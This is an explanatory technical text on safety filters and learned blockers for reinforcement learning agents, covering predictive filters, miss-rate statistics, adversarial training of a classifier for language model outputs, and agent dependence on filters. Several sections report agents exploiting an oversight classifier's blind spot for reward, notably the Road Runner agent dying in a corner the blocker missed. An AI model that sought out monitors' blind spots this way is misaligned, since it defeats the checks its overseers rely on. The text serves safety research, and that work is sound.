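A *predictive safety filter* does not need a barrier function. At each step it looks for a plan that starts with the agent's proposal and leads to a region already known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed such a filter for reinforcement learning. Engineers supply a model, the limits on states and actions, and a *terminal safe set*, a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe for ever. The filter then works as follows:

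1. It searches for a sequence of N actions that stays within all limits and ends in the terminal safe set. Among such plans, it chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal.
2. If it finds a plan, it executes the first action and plans afresh at the next step.
3. If it finds none, it looks for a plan one step shorter, and goes on shortening the plan at each failure until it can plan N steps ahead again or the system reaches the terminal safe set.

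The third step always works if the model is exact, because the rest of the last successful plan is still a valid way back. The filter can therefore let the agent go anywhere from which it has a plan for getting back.

For the cart, the terminal safe set can be all states in which it is standing still on solid ground. Suppose again that it is 6 metres from the ledge at 4 m/s and the filter acts every half second. If the cart accelerated at the proposed +1 m/s² for one step, it could no longer stop before the ledge, so no valid plan begins that way. The closest first action with a valid plan is 0, followed by four steps of full braking that end at the edge. The predictive filter therefore lets the cart coast where the barrier filter with α = 1 made it brake at 1 m/s².

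This calculation used a five-step plan. With four steps, the cart must slow by 1 m/s in every step to stop by the end of the plan, so the only valid plan is to brake fully from the first step. Above 4 m/s, a four-step filter finds no valid plan, even if the ledge is a kilometre away. A short horizon saves computing time but makes the filter needlessly strict.

When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits as the plan looks further ahead, to leave room for the true path to drift from the predicted one. They also confine plans to states and actions where the model's error is probably small. They prove that, for any chosen tightening, the system stays safe at all times with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and the first planning problem has a solution. The proof assumes a valid terminal safe set, a system that feedback can steer back towards a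 planned path, and error estimates that hold for the whole run.

The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The terminal safe set was a small region around the hanging position, so the filter let the pendulum rise only when it had a way to bring it back down. After eight short attempts, the learner had raised the pendulum with no violations, and the filter stepped in less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits. The settings came from trial simulations, not from the theorem. The filter's formula tightened every limit by about 38 per cent by the end of a 20-step plan.

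In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warned that small departures from the model can leave such a filter without a solution and put the system at risk. They added a second planning problem that always has a solution because it can break the limits for a penalty. Under the assumptions of their proof, following that solution brings the system back to states where the original filter works. A barrier function pulls a system back in a similar way, and they proved that the new problem defines one.

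### What each kind of filter has to know

The simplest filter switches to a backup controller, like the backup policy of Hans and colleagues, whenever the proposed action would lead to a state from which the backup could not recover. On the cart, when the agent proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the filter instead brakes fully at 2 m/s². This method needs only one prediction per step, but it cannot make a milder correction. An agent that does not know about the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action, so control switches back and forth between the agent and the backup, and the motion becomes jerky.

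*Reachability-based* filters compute the largest safe set in advance, as the grid procedure did for the cart, and then stop the agent from leaving it. This gives the agent as much freedom as safety allows, but the grid becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, it has 10,000 points for the cart's distance and speed, and a trillion for a machine with six variables. Oh and colleagues cite work that replaces the grid with neural networks for walking robots, air traffic control and car racing.

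The table compares the four filters and shows the action each one takes when the cart is at 6 metres, moving at 4 m/s, and the agent proposes +1 m/s². All four run their checks every half second.

| Filter | What it must know | Computing cost | Action on the cart | Common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a backup | A backup controller and a model to predict its results | One simulation per step | −2 m/s² | The backup cannot rescue the system, or the prediction is wrong |
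| Barrier function, α = 1 | A valid h and a model of its rate of change | A small optimisation or a formula | −1 m/s² | h ignores the limits of the brakes, conditions conflict, or checks come too late |
| Predictive, five steps | A model and a terminal safe set | A planning problem at every step | 0 | The plan is too short, or the solver finds nothing in time |
| Reachability | A model and bounds on disturbances | Very high in advance, low afterwards | 0, if it picks the closest safe action | The system has too many variables, or a learned approximation is wrong |

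Disturbances and delays affect all four. If engineers know how strong gusts of wind can be, they can shrink the filter's safe set to allow for them. The filter can allow for a delay by predicting where the system will be when the action takes effect. Both measures make the filter stricter, and neither helps if the real disturbance or delay is larger than the engineers assumed.

### A predictive filter on a drifting car

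Engineers now often add safety filters to reinforcement learners. Mestres and colleagues cite examples including the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Cheng and colleagues, and work from 2025. They also note that filters are hard to use in modern training, which runs many copies of the environment in parallel on graphics processors, because solving an optimisation problem for every action in every copy takes too much computation.

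*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) describes training a planner for a car that drifts, sliding its rear wheels through a bend. The agent chose how sharply the car should turn and estimated how slippery the road was. The filter adjusted only how sharply the car turned, planning ten steps ahead and trying to keep it within 1.5 metres of the intended path. A separate controller then worked out the steering and the force on the rear wheels.

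In an 18-second simulated drift, the average sideways error was 26 per cent lower with the filter than without it, and the average heading error was 42 per cent lower. The planner also learned in fewer episodes, though training took about 19 hours instead of 17. These improvements in driving quality don't show that the filter kept the car safe. Early in training, the filter corrected the agent heavily, but the car still strayed 5 metres from the path, the distance at which an episode ended and more than three times the limit in the filter's own planning problem.

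Zhou and colleagues left out the terminal safe set, so a plan could stay within the limits for ten steps and end in a state where the car could no longer avoid breaking them. The filter also treated the car's speed and slide angle as constant during planning, and it did not check the agent's estimate of the road's grip. Wabersich and Zeilinger's proof therefore does not apply to this filter, and the evidence for it is one measured improvement in simulation.

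### Filters that learn what is safe

Some recent filters learn from experience instead of relying on a model. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the form of a predictive filter's quadratic program but used reinforcement learning to set most of its numbers. Training penalized the filter for breaking a limit or changing the proposed action, and rewarded it for leaving the action almost unchanged. At each step, the filter runs a fixed number of solver iterations, about ten, so the amount of computation is predictable. It needed 36 to 120 times fewer arithmetic operations than a standard predictive filter.

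In one test, a controller had to balance a pole on a moving cart while random errors disturbed its commands. The table gives the percentage of steps that broke a safety limit when the errors averaged 5 or 8 units and the strongest command allowed was 10. In the tracking task, the controller also had to follow a moving target that came right up to the limit.

| Filter | Balancing, error 5 | Balancing, error 8 | Tracking, error 5 | Tracking, error 8 |
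|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.67 | 85.31 | 23.31 | 97.33 |
| Standard predictive filter | 0 | No solution | 68.08 | No solution |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.37 | 9.56 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Yin and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the error was 5, tracking was worse with the standard filter than with no filter. The filter planned with a linear model of a nonlinear system, so its guarantee did not apply. It also failed on a simpler system that its model described exactly. In that case the rest of its previous plan should still have been available, so the failure probably came from how the researchers set up the comparison.

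Each result for the learned filter comes from 100 simulated episodes. A filter that failed in 2 per cent of episodes would still have a 13 per cent chance of no failures in 100. The "verifiable" in the title refers to a separate test that could prove the filter safe for every starting state in a given set and every possible proposed action. The test needs the system's true equations, which must be linear, even though the filter learns without them. It also assumes that the solver runs until it finds the exact answer, and the general problem is computationally hard. Yin and colleagues describe a cheaper calculation that could settle some cases, but they report no completed certificate for the filters they tested.

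*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) filters the actions of a humanoid robot with 29 joints, far more than a reachability grid could handle. One network estimates the worst harm that will follow from an action if the robot then acts as safely as possible. A second network changes the proposed action as little as it can while keeping that estimate below a threshold. The agent trains with this filter in place and receives only its ordinary task reward. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter of this kind does not reduce long-run performance, but a learned filter is only approximate.

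FAITH's filter also works in unrecoverable states, where an ordinary filter has no action to return. It moves towards the action with the least predicted harm, without switching to another controller. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the mathematically best controller on a simple system much like the cart. FAITH's filter was safe from every starting state where safety was possible, and from the others it did as little harm as the best controller. A barrier filter that did not account for the limit on acceleration was safe in 99.95 per cent of runs with α at 0.5 and in none with α at 3.

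The humanoid had to walk while keeping every part of its body out of zones that stood for people. With FAITH, it succeeded in all but two of 4,096 simulated runs (99.95 per cent) and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward. With no filter, it succeeded in 80.37 per cent of the same number of runs. A barrier filter that treated the robot as a single moving point matched FAITH's safety rate at its strictest settings, but with less reward. When the filter was loosened by raising α to 5, its safety rate fell to 94.80 per cent. With an accurate model, raising α would not have made the robot less safe.

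In a harder test, the robot was pushed at the start of each run. It stayed out of the protected zones in 85.45 per cent of runs with FAITH, compared with 84.52 per cent with the best barrier filter and 21.53 per cent without a filter. With FAITH, the robot often fell away from the protected zone instead of keeping its balance, which lowered its reward. Nobody knows how many of the remaining failures any controller could have prevented, because the true safe set of such a robot is unknown.

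Zhang and colleagues say that their filter has no formal guarantee. Its safety depended heavily on training choices. When they trained with a quarter of the usual penalty for predicted harm, the safety rate on the simple system fell from 100 per cent to 0.01 per cent. They also demonstrated the controller on a real robot, but gave no safety statistics. The robot kept its balance after a light push and fell away from a row of boxes after a strong one. Its controller updated fifty times a second but its laser scanner only ten, so the controller used positions up to a tenth of a second old. They did not measure the effect of this delay.

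## How misses add up and how learning seeks them out

With a learned safety filter, Zhang and colleagues' humanoid robot entered a protected zone in two of 4,096 simulated runs. At that rate, it would enter one about five times in 10,000 runs. The number of catastrophes depends on the blocker's error rate and on how often the agent attempts something the blocker needs to stop.

### From a miss rate to the chance of a catastrophe

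Let q be the attempt rate, the chance that the agent proposes a catastrophic action at any one step. Let m be the miss rate, the share of those proposals that the blocker lets through. Each step then brings a catastrophe with probability qm. If the steps are independent, the agent gets through N of them safely with probability (1 − qm)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − qm)^N

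The expected number of catastrophes is Nqm. When Nqm is small, P is close to Nqm. When Nqm is 1, P is about 63 per cent, and when it is 5, P is over 99 per cent.

In Pong, Saunders and colleagues' trained agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, or about 1,000 times over 100 million frames.

| Miss rate | Expected catastrophes in 100 million frames | Chance of at least one |
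|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

To keep the expected number below 0.01, the blocker must miss fewer than one attempt in 100,000.

The start of training can be as dangerous as everything that follows. A new Pong agent at first tried to enter the forbidden zone once every 166 frames, and it took 200,000 frames to learn to avoid it. At that early rate, it would have made about 1,200 attempts while learning, more than in the next 100 million frames. The human watched only about the first 20,000 frames, so the classifier would have had to handle most of these attempts.

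### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the blocker stops every one of n catastrophic actions in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − m)^n. When that chance is below 5 per cent, the tester can rule out m with 95 per cent confidence. Solving (1 − m)^n = 0.05 gives

m ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

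The Pong overseers labelled 120 catastrophic actions, and Saunders and colleagues tested the classifier on held-out data. Even if all 120 had been in the test set, a perfect score would have shown only that the miss rate was below 2.5 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 attempts at catastrophic actions would lead to 25 catastrophes.

Showing that the miss rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 catastrophic examples with no misses, or about 470,000 with one miss. At the rate the Pong agent attempts catastrophes early in training, and at 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to label continuously for 461 days to collect 300,000 examples. If the agent had already learned to avoid the zone, it would take about 760 years.

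Testers can also count failures per run instead of per action. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) tested learned filters on a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 23 of 50 runs. With the best filter, it did so in one of 50.

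They showed that if k of N test runs fail, the probability that a new run will be safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion. If no run fails, this reduces to the rule of three. With one failure in 50 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The steps within a run need not be independent, but the starting states must be drawn independently from the same distribution as in real use.

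### When the tests are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each test example is an independent draw from the catastrophic actions that the agent will later propose. Video game frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. Suppose 300,000 test frames come from only 100 different situations, and the blocker is either right about every frame in a situation or wrong about every frame. The test is then equivalent to 100 trials, so a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 3 per cent.

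Attempts in Pong also came in bursts. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Bursts don't change the expected number of catastrophes, Nqm, but they make a clean test more likely to be luck, since the test may fall in a quiet period.

The labels are another shared cause of error. If the overseer wrongly marks one kind of catastrophe as safe, the classifier will learn the mistake. If the overseer also labels the test data, the test will count the classifier's mistakes as correct.

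Other misses come from situations that are rare or absent in the test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two networks that predict failures. One, SafeFall, missed a larger share of the unsafe episodes, particularly during disturbances on uneven ground. The other was designed to be more cautious in unfamiliar conditions and raised more false alarms.

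### Why learning raises the miss rate

In all these examples, the agent runs into the blocker's errors by accident. But these errors can earn the agent reward, and a learning agent repeats whatever earns reward.

Suppose there are 1,000 versions of a catastrophic action, and the blocker recognises 999 of them. The remaining version earns more reward than any safe action. A new agent tries all the versions equally often, so the miss rate is 0.1 per cent. The agent gets a penalty for each blocked attempt, so it proposes the blocked versions less and less often. The table shows how the miss rate rises even if the agent proposes the missed version no more often than it did at first.

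| How often the agent proposes each blocked version | Miss rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| As often as at the start | 0.1% |
| 100 times less often | 9% |
| 1,000 times less often | 50% |
| 100,000 times less often | 99% |

The agent will more often propose the version that the blocker misses, because it earns such a high reward. The miss rate approaches 100 per cent even though the blocker hasn't changed. Meanwhile, the number of blocked actions falls and the reward rises, just as they would if the agent were learning to behave well.

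The agent can find the version the blocker misses without understanding the blocker. If it tries versions at random, it will find the missed one after about 1,000 attempts on average. At a new Pong agent's rate of attempts, that takes about 166,000 frames.

Training doesn't push an agent toward a blocker's misses if they earn no reward. In ordinary Pong, entering the forbidden zone earned no points, so the agents had little incentive to find a way past the blocker. One agent did have an incentive, because Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded it for entering the zone, but the blocker stopped it too.

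A blocker that never changes resembles a fixed opponent in a game. Adam Gleave, who had trained agents to defeat one particular opponent, said in an interview that the agents often won easily, with behaviour that looked silly but exploited some "bug" in the opponent (Filan, 2020).

### The Road Runner blind spot

Saunders and colleagues saw this happen in Road Runner, where the player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote. The catastrophe was losing a life on Level 1, which the player can easily avoid by running away. But reinforcement learning agents were already known to use a trick called the Score Exploit. An agent that dies at exactly the right moment has to repeat part of Level 1, which earns it more reward than moving on to Level 2, because Level 2 takes a long time to master.

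The first blocker described in detail stopped the usual form of the trick. Deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few spikes. The agent's score fell during these spikes, so training did not reinforce the actions that caused them. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

Videos showed that the agent had found another way to die. It moved along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presumed that the classifier failed there because this position looks different from the others on the screen. In preliminary experiments with an even earlier blocker, agents had found different weaknesses. Saunders and colleagues described the agent as randomly searching for *adversarial examples*, inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

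This blocker would have looked good in a trial of 15 million frames. The 20 minutes of label correction described earlier cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Twenty minutes is little work for such a gain, but the researchers knew to look for errors only because the agent had died so often. At 0.002 deaths per frame, an agent dies about 2,000 times in a million frames. The repaired blocker was still far from safe. At 0.0001 deaths per frame, the chance of at least one death is 63 per cent after 10,000 frames and over 99 per cent after 50,000.

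### Bringing the overseer back

Saunders and colleagues suggested, but did not test, several periods of human oversight, so that the human could label new examples as the agent's behaviour changed. In the example with 1,000 versions, the timing of these periods would matter a great deal. If the human is watching when the agent first proposes the missed version, the human can block it, and the label can correct the classifier before the agent has earned any reward from it. If the human returns later, there will be plenty of examples to label, because the agent will be proposing little else, but many catastrophes will already have happened.

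Some recent systems update the blocker automatically. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system uses the agent's experience to improve an estimated model of the environment, then recomputes the shield from that model. In most of the test environments, this led to about as many safety violations as using a shield computed from the true model. The first update usually changed the shield so much that the agent was effectively in a different environment and had to adapt before its reward recovered.

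It also helps to train the blocker before the agent starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a network that estimates the risk of whole manoeuvres, such as driving into the next area of a map. The agent had to keep out of a military zone and, during school hours, away from a school. With a network trained in advance, the agent committed almost no violations. When the network learned during the run, the agent committed 87 and 83 per cent fewer violations than with the two other methods that reliably solved the task. The remaining violations would still be unacceptable if each were a catastrophe.

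### Attacking the classifier before the agent does

Developers can also apply Christiano's search for failures to the classifier and train it on the mistakes they find, which is called *adversarial training*. In 2022 Ziegler and colleagues tried this on a classifier that filtered a language model's continuations of short story excerpts. They counted any continuation in which a character was injured as a "catastrophe".

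After training the classifier on ordinary examples, they attacked it in three ways, retraining it after each:

- People wrote injurious continuations that the classifier rated as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, reworded these, which gave another 12,514.
- People rewrote continuations with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score. This gave 4,904 more.

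They tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary continuations, each labelled by at least two people, and 2,447 of these were injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injurious continuations, and an intermediate one missed three. Two misses is a rate of about 0.08 per cent, though the true rate could be three times higher. This random test was too small to show whether the attacks had made the classifier any safer.

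Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long a person took to find a new mistake. With the tool, the average time rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one, and without the tool it rose from 20 to 44. The final classifier's mistakes also seemed less serious. The worst in a sample of ten from the original classifier was a remark that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died earlier.

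These figures depend on who is attacking. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant mistakes than the hired workers had, including direct injuries. Also, 26 minutes is short compared with the days that a reinforcement learning agent may spend looking for a mistake that earns reward.

The low miss rate on ordinary text came more from a strict threshold than from the attacks. The filter rejected any continuation that the classifier scored above about 0.2 per cent. This blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations but hardly affected story quality, because the language model could generate another. Ziegler and colleagues did not know whether such strict thresholds would be practical in more open-ended tasks. They thought larger classifiers would make far fewer mistakes, but that the situation would remain much the same.

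### Several checks with the same blind spot

Adding more blockers reduces misses much less when the blockers fail on the same actions. If three blockers each miss 1 per cent of catastrophic actions, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one catastrophic action in a million. But if half of each blocker's misses are of a kind that all three fail to recognise, the combined miss rate is about 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times higher. A learning agent that finds this shared blind spot gets past all three blockers.

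The classifiers of Ziegler and colleagues shared blind spots. Continuations that people had written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The classifiers had the same design and much of the same training data, so stacking them would have given much less protection than one would expect from their separate miss rates. A computed shield and a trained classifier might share fewer mistakes, since the shield depends on a model and a written rule and the classifier on examples. They could still share a faulty sensor or a mistaken idea of what counts as a catastrophe.

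Tabbara and colleagues combined five learned filters for their overtaking car. The filters differed only in their random seeds, yet individually they failed in 2 to 22 per cent of the 50 runs, with an average of 8 per cent. The combination failed in 4 per cent. It intervened only if all five filters classified the next state as unsafe, whereas in a stack of vetoes any one filter can intervene, so this result doesn't tell us how well such a stack would work.

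Extra interventions can also cause accidents, as they did with the worst of the five filters. Its safety estimates were the least accurate, so Tabbara and colleagues' method gave it the largest safety margin. It therefore often took control while the car was still far from danger. Its recovery policy had been trained mostly on states close to danger and behaved unpredictably elsewhere.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

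When a test finds no failures, counting them doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. One kind of failure they studied was giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model may refuse a request nearly every time but still have a small probability of complying. They estimated this probability for each request in a test, then used the highest values to predict the worst cases in a much larger set of requests.

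Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 requests have at least a 10⁻⁴ probability of causing a failure, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes it will shrink by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous 1 in 10,000 would then reach about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6 per cent, and the most dangerous 1 in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2 per cent. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten highest values in the test.

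To get the chance of at least one failure, they used

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability of failure on request i. This is the compounding formula again, with a separate probability for each request. The total can be high even if no single request is very dangerous.

When the method used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of the cases involving dangerous instructions. Underestimates are the worse error for a safety decision, and in forecasts of the single most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

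The same approach might work for a blocker that outputs a danger score. Testers could use how close the caught catastrophes scored to the threshold to estimate how often one would fall below it. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and they drew the small and large sets from the same source and did not study what happens when the requests change. A learning agent changes its own proposals, and in Road Runner the agent eventually concentrated on a spot where the blocker failed.

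### Statistical guarantees for learned blockers

Learned filters come without the proofs that support computed shields. Some recent work adds guarantees by measuring a filter's errors and allowing for them.

Tabbara and colleagues took 10,000 states from simulated runs and compared the safety that each network predicted with what happened when its recovery policy took over. Before deciding whether to intervene, the method subtracts a margin from every prediction that is large enough to cover a chosen share of the overestimates. This is a form of *conformal prediction*, which turns past errors into error bars without assuming much about how the predictions were made. It does assume that new states resemble the ones used to set the margin. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledged that changing the margin changes which states the car visits, so they tested the finished system again on whole runs.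 If the agent continues to learn, its runs will change and that test will have to be repeated.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, let the margin change while the system runs. After each step, the filter checks whether its prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin. It then updates a number αₜ, which sets the size of the next margin:

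αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise, α is the error rate the engineers will accept, and λ controls how quickly αₜ adjusts. Each error lowers αₜ and widens the margin, and each step without an error narrows it slightly. In the long run, the share of steps on which the margin is too small approaches α, even if conditions change. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee because it limits the rate of errors but doesn't rule out any particular error.

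In one test, a simulated car had to reach targets and avoid obstacles using only camera images. Out of 1,000 steps, an average of 287 were unsafe without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and 20 with the adaptive margin and α set to 0.1. The car reached 5.92 targets per run without a filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with the adaptive margin.

"Unsafe" here means that the filter's own network gave the state a poor safety value, so these are not counts of collisions. The error check also relies heavily on the same network's estimate one step later. If the network fails to detect a danger at both steps, the filter may record no error and leave the margin unchanged, so a blind spot like the one in Road Runner could persist.

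An error rate of 10 per cent is also far too high for catastrophes, and the method becomes impractical if α is very small. Suppose α is one in 100,000. An early error lowers αₜ by almost λ, and each later step without an error raises it by only λ/100,000. While αₜ is below zero, the margin is infinite and the recovery policy has complete control. One early error could therefore stop the agent from acting for nearly 100,000 steps.

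Other guarantees depend on how well a network has learned. In *ProSh* (2025), a network estimates the risk of each action, and a shield uses these estimates to adjust the agent's action probabilities before the agent chooses. The safety guarantee gets stronger as the network's error shrinks. The error is guaranteed to shrink to zero if the learner stores its estimates in a table and explores enough. For neural networks, the supporting results cover very large networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training.

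In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields that broke the safety limit often earned high rewards, so high rewards don't show that the estimates are accurate.

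## What the agent learns under a blocker, and what remains when it is removed

Every guarantee described so far covers an agent and its blocker together. Engineers sometimes want to remove the blocker after training because the machine lacks the computing power to run it or has sensors too noisy for the blocker to rely on. A blocker may also fail. The agent's behavior without the blocker depends on what it learned while the blocker was correcting it, and on whether it still remembers it.

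### Which action gets the credit

A reinforcement learning agent improves by using records of what it did, what reward followed and which state came next. When a blocker replaces the agent's proposed action before it reaches the environment, the engineers have to decide whether to record the proposed action or the replacement, and with what reward.

Suppose again that a pedestrian is crossing, the agent proposes to accelerate, and the blocker brakes instead. Braking earns a reward of −2 because it loses time, and the rest of the journey is worth 10, so braking is worth 8. The table shows the value the agent learns for accelerating in this state under four ways of recording this step.

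| What the agent records | Value it learns for accelerating |
|---|---|
| Its proposal, with the reward that braking earned | 8 |
| Only the braking | None, so its initial guess stands |
| Its proposal, with a penalty of 1 subtracted from the reward | 7 |
| Its proposal, with a reward of −1 instead of the one that braking earned | 9 |

If the agent credits its proposal with the outcome, it learns a value of 8 for both accelerating and braking. These values are correct while the blocker is running, since the car brakes whichever action the agent proposes. But the agent has no reason to prefer braking, so it may well accelerate if someone switches the blocker off.

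If the agent records only the braking, it learns nothing about accelerating. A neural network estimates the value of an untried action from similar situations, and accelerating is usually good on an empty road. If the estimate is above 8, the agent keeps proposing to accelerate and the blocker keeps stopping it, and these records contain nothing to correct the estimate.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward makes braking the better choice, so the agent learns to brake by itself. Replacing the reward with a penalty is riskier. In the example, the penalty of −1 is better than the reward for braking, so the agent earns more by proposing to accelerate and letting the blocker brake. Saunders and colleagues replaced the reward, so their penalty must be worse than the reward for any safe action.

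The agent can still rely on the blocker even when a penalty is subtracted from its reward. Suppose the blocker brakes more skilfully than the agent can, and the agent's best attempt at braking is worth only 5. Proposing to accelerate is then worth 7 after the penalty, so it is the best policy the agent has learned.

Alshiekh and colleagues considered two update rules for a shield that corrects the agent's choice. Under both, the agent credits the executed action with the reward it earned. One rule also gives that reward to the blocked proposal. The agent then never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, and an optimal policy can propose them, which does no harm while the shield replaces them with safe ones. The other rule punishes the blocked proposal. The agent can then learn that an action is unsafe without ever violating the safety requirement, but nothing guarantees that its final policy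 contains no unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore concluded that the shield must stay on after training under either rule.

If the shield instead gives the agent a list of allowed actions, the agent never proposes forbidden ones, so it learns nothing about their value.

### Pong agents that kept forgetting

A penalty affects the agent's behaviour only while the agent retains what it learned from it. In Pong, the agent trained by Saunders and colleagues still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in every 100 episodes after it had mastered the game. This may have been chance, because the agent drew each action at random using probabilities from its network and would occasionally draw a bad one. Continued training may also have been erasing what the agent had learned.

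To find out, they removed the randomness by making the agent always take the most probable action. Separately, they froze the network by setting the learning rate to zero. The table shows the number of attempted catastrophes per episode.

| | Actions drawn at random | Most probable action always taken |
|---|---|---|
| Learning continues | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning stopped | 0.003 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued made the agent more than six times worse, so chance was not the main cause. Stopping the learning cut the attempts to a quarter, and doing both eliminated them. Forgetting would also explain the drift described earlier, in which the mastered agent's probability of a catastrophic action ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3. An agent that always takes the most probable action will probably enter the zone whenever this drift makes the catastrophic action the most probable,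 whereas an agent that samples its actions will do so only some of the time.

Avoiding the zone contributes to the forgetting, because the agent's recent experience then contains no examples of the zone, and updates that improve its play elsewhere can change the weights that kept it away. The agent then tries to enter the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Without a blocker, each cycle would include at least one catastrophe instead of just a penalty.

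Zachary Lipton and colleagues described this cycle in 2016 and called it a Sisyphean curse, after the man in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill for ever. Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, uses a second network, separate from the policy, to predict the chance that a catastrophe is near. This network trains on saved examples of safe states and of states shortly before a catastrophe. The agent subtracts a multiple of the prediction from its estimate of future reward, so the penalty remains even when the agent hasn't met the danger recently. The second network needs examples of catastrophes, but a blocker could supply near misses instead, since every blocked proposal marks a dangerous state. The network can still miss dangers unlike its examples.

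Anyone planning to remove a blocker could at least stop training first, but a frozen agent cannot adapt to new conditions. In Pong, the timing of the freeze would also matter, because the agent could be close to either end of the range between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

### Testing agents with the filter on and off

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs its safety filter to behave safely and do its task. To look for dependence, they trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and crediting rule, varying only the random seed within each ten. They then tested each trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

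In one task, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, it had to dock one spacecraft with another, starting 100 to 150 metres away and arriving within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres as the craft approached.

The table gives the share of successful runs for agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The filter simulated a backup controller and switched to it when necessary. In the groups with a penalty, the agent lost some reward each time the filter intervened.

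| Task | Penalty | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In 2D docking, the agents clearly depended on the filter, and the penalty reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. In 3D docking, the agents trained with a penalty did as well without the filter as with it. Those trained without a penalty docked only about half the time, with or without the filter, so they had mostly failed to learn the task.

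The pendulum agents in the table showed no dependence, probably because their reward already fell as the pendulum tilted. In the tests, the filter never had to intervene, and agents trained without a filter also kept the pendulum up. In docking, the agent is rewarded for getting closer, and early rewards count more than late ones, so it gains by flying faster than the filter allows. Dependence seems most likely when the filter stops the agent from doing something that would increase its reward.

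An agent can succeed without the filter and still depend on it for safety. With another filter, which used an explicit formula for the safe set to decide when to switch to the backup, the 2D agents trained without a penalty docked in 85 per cent of runs with the filter on and 83 per cent with it off. But with the filter off, they broke the safety rules on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. The agents trained with a penalty docked in 89 per cent of runs with the filter off and broke the rules on about one step in 565, but they took three times as long to dock.

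Agents trained with no filter, but with a penalty for breaking the rules, broke them about this rarely. Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that such agents were consistently among the best performers when tested without a filter. But these agents broke the rules during training, which a blocker is supposed to prevent. When training has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalising the agent whenever the filter intervenes.

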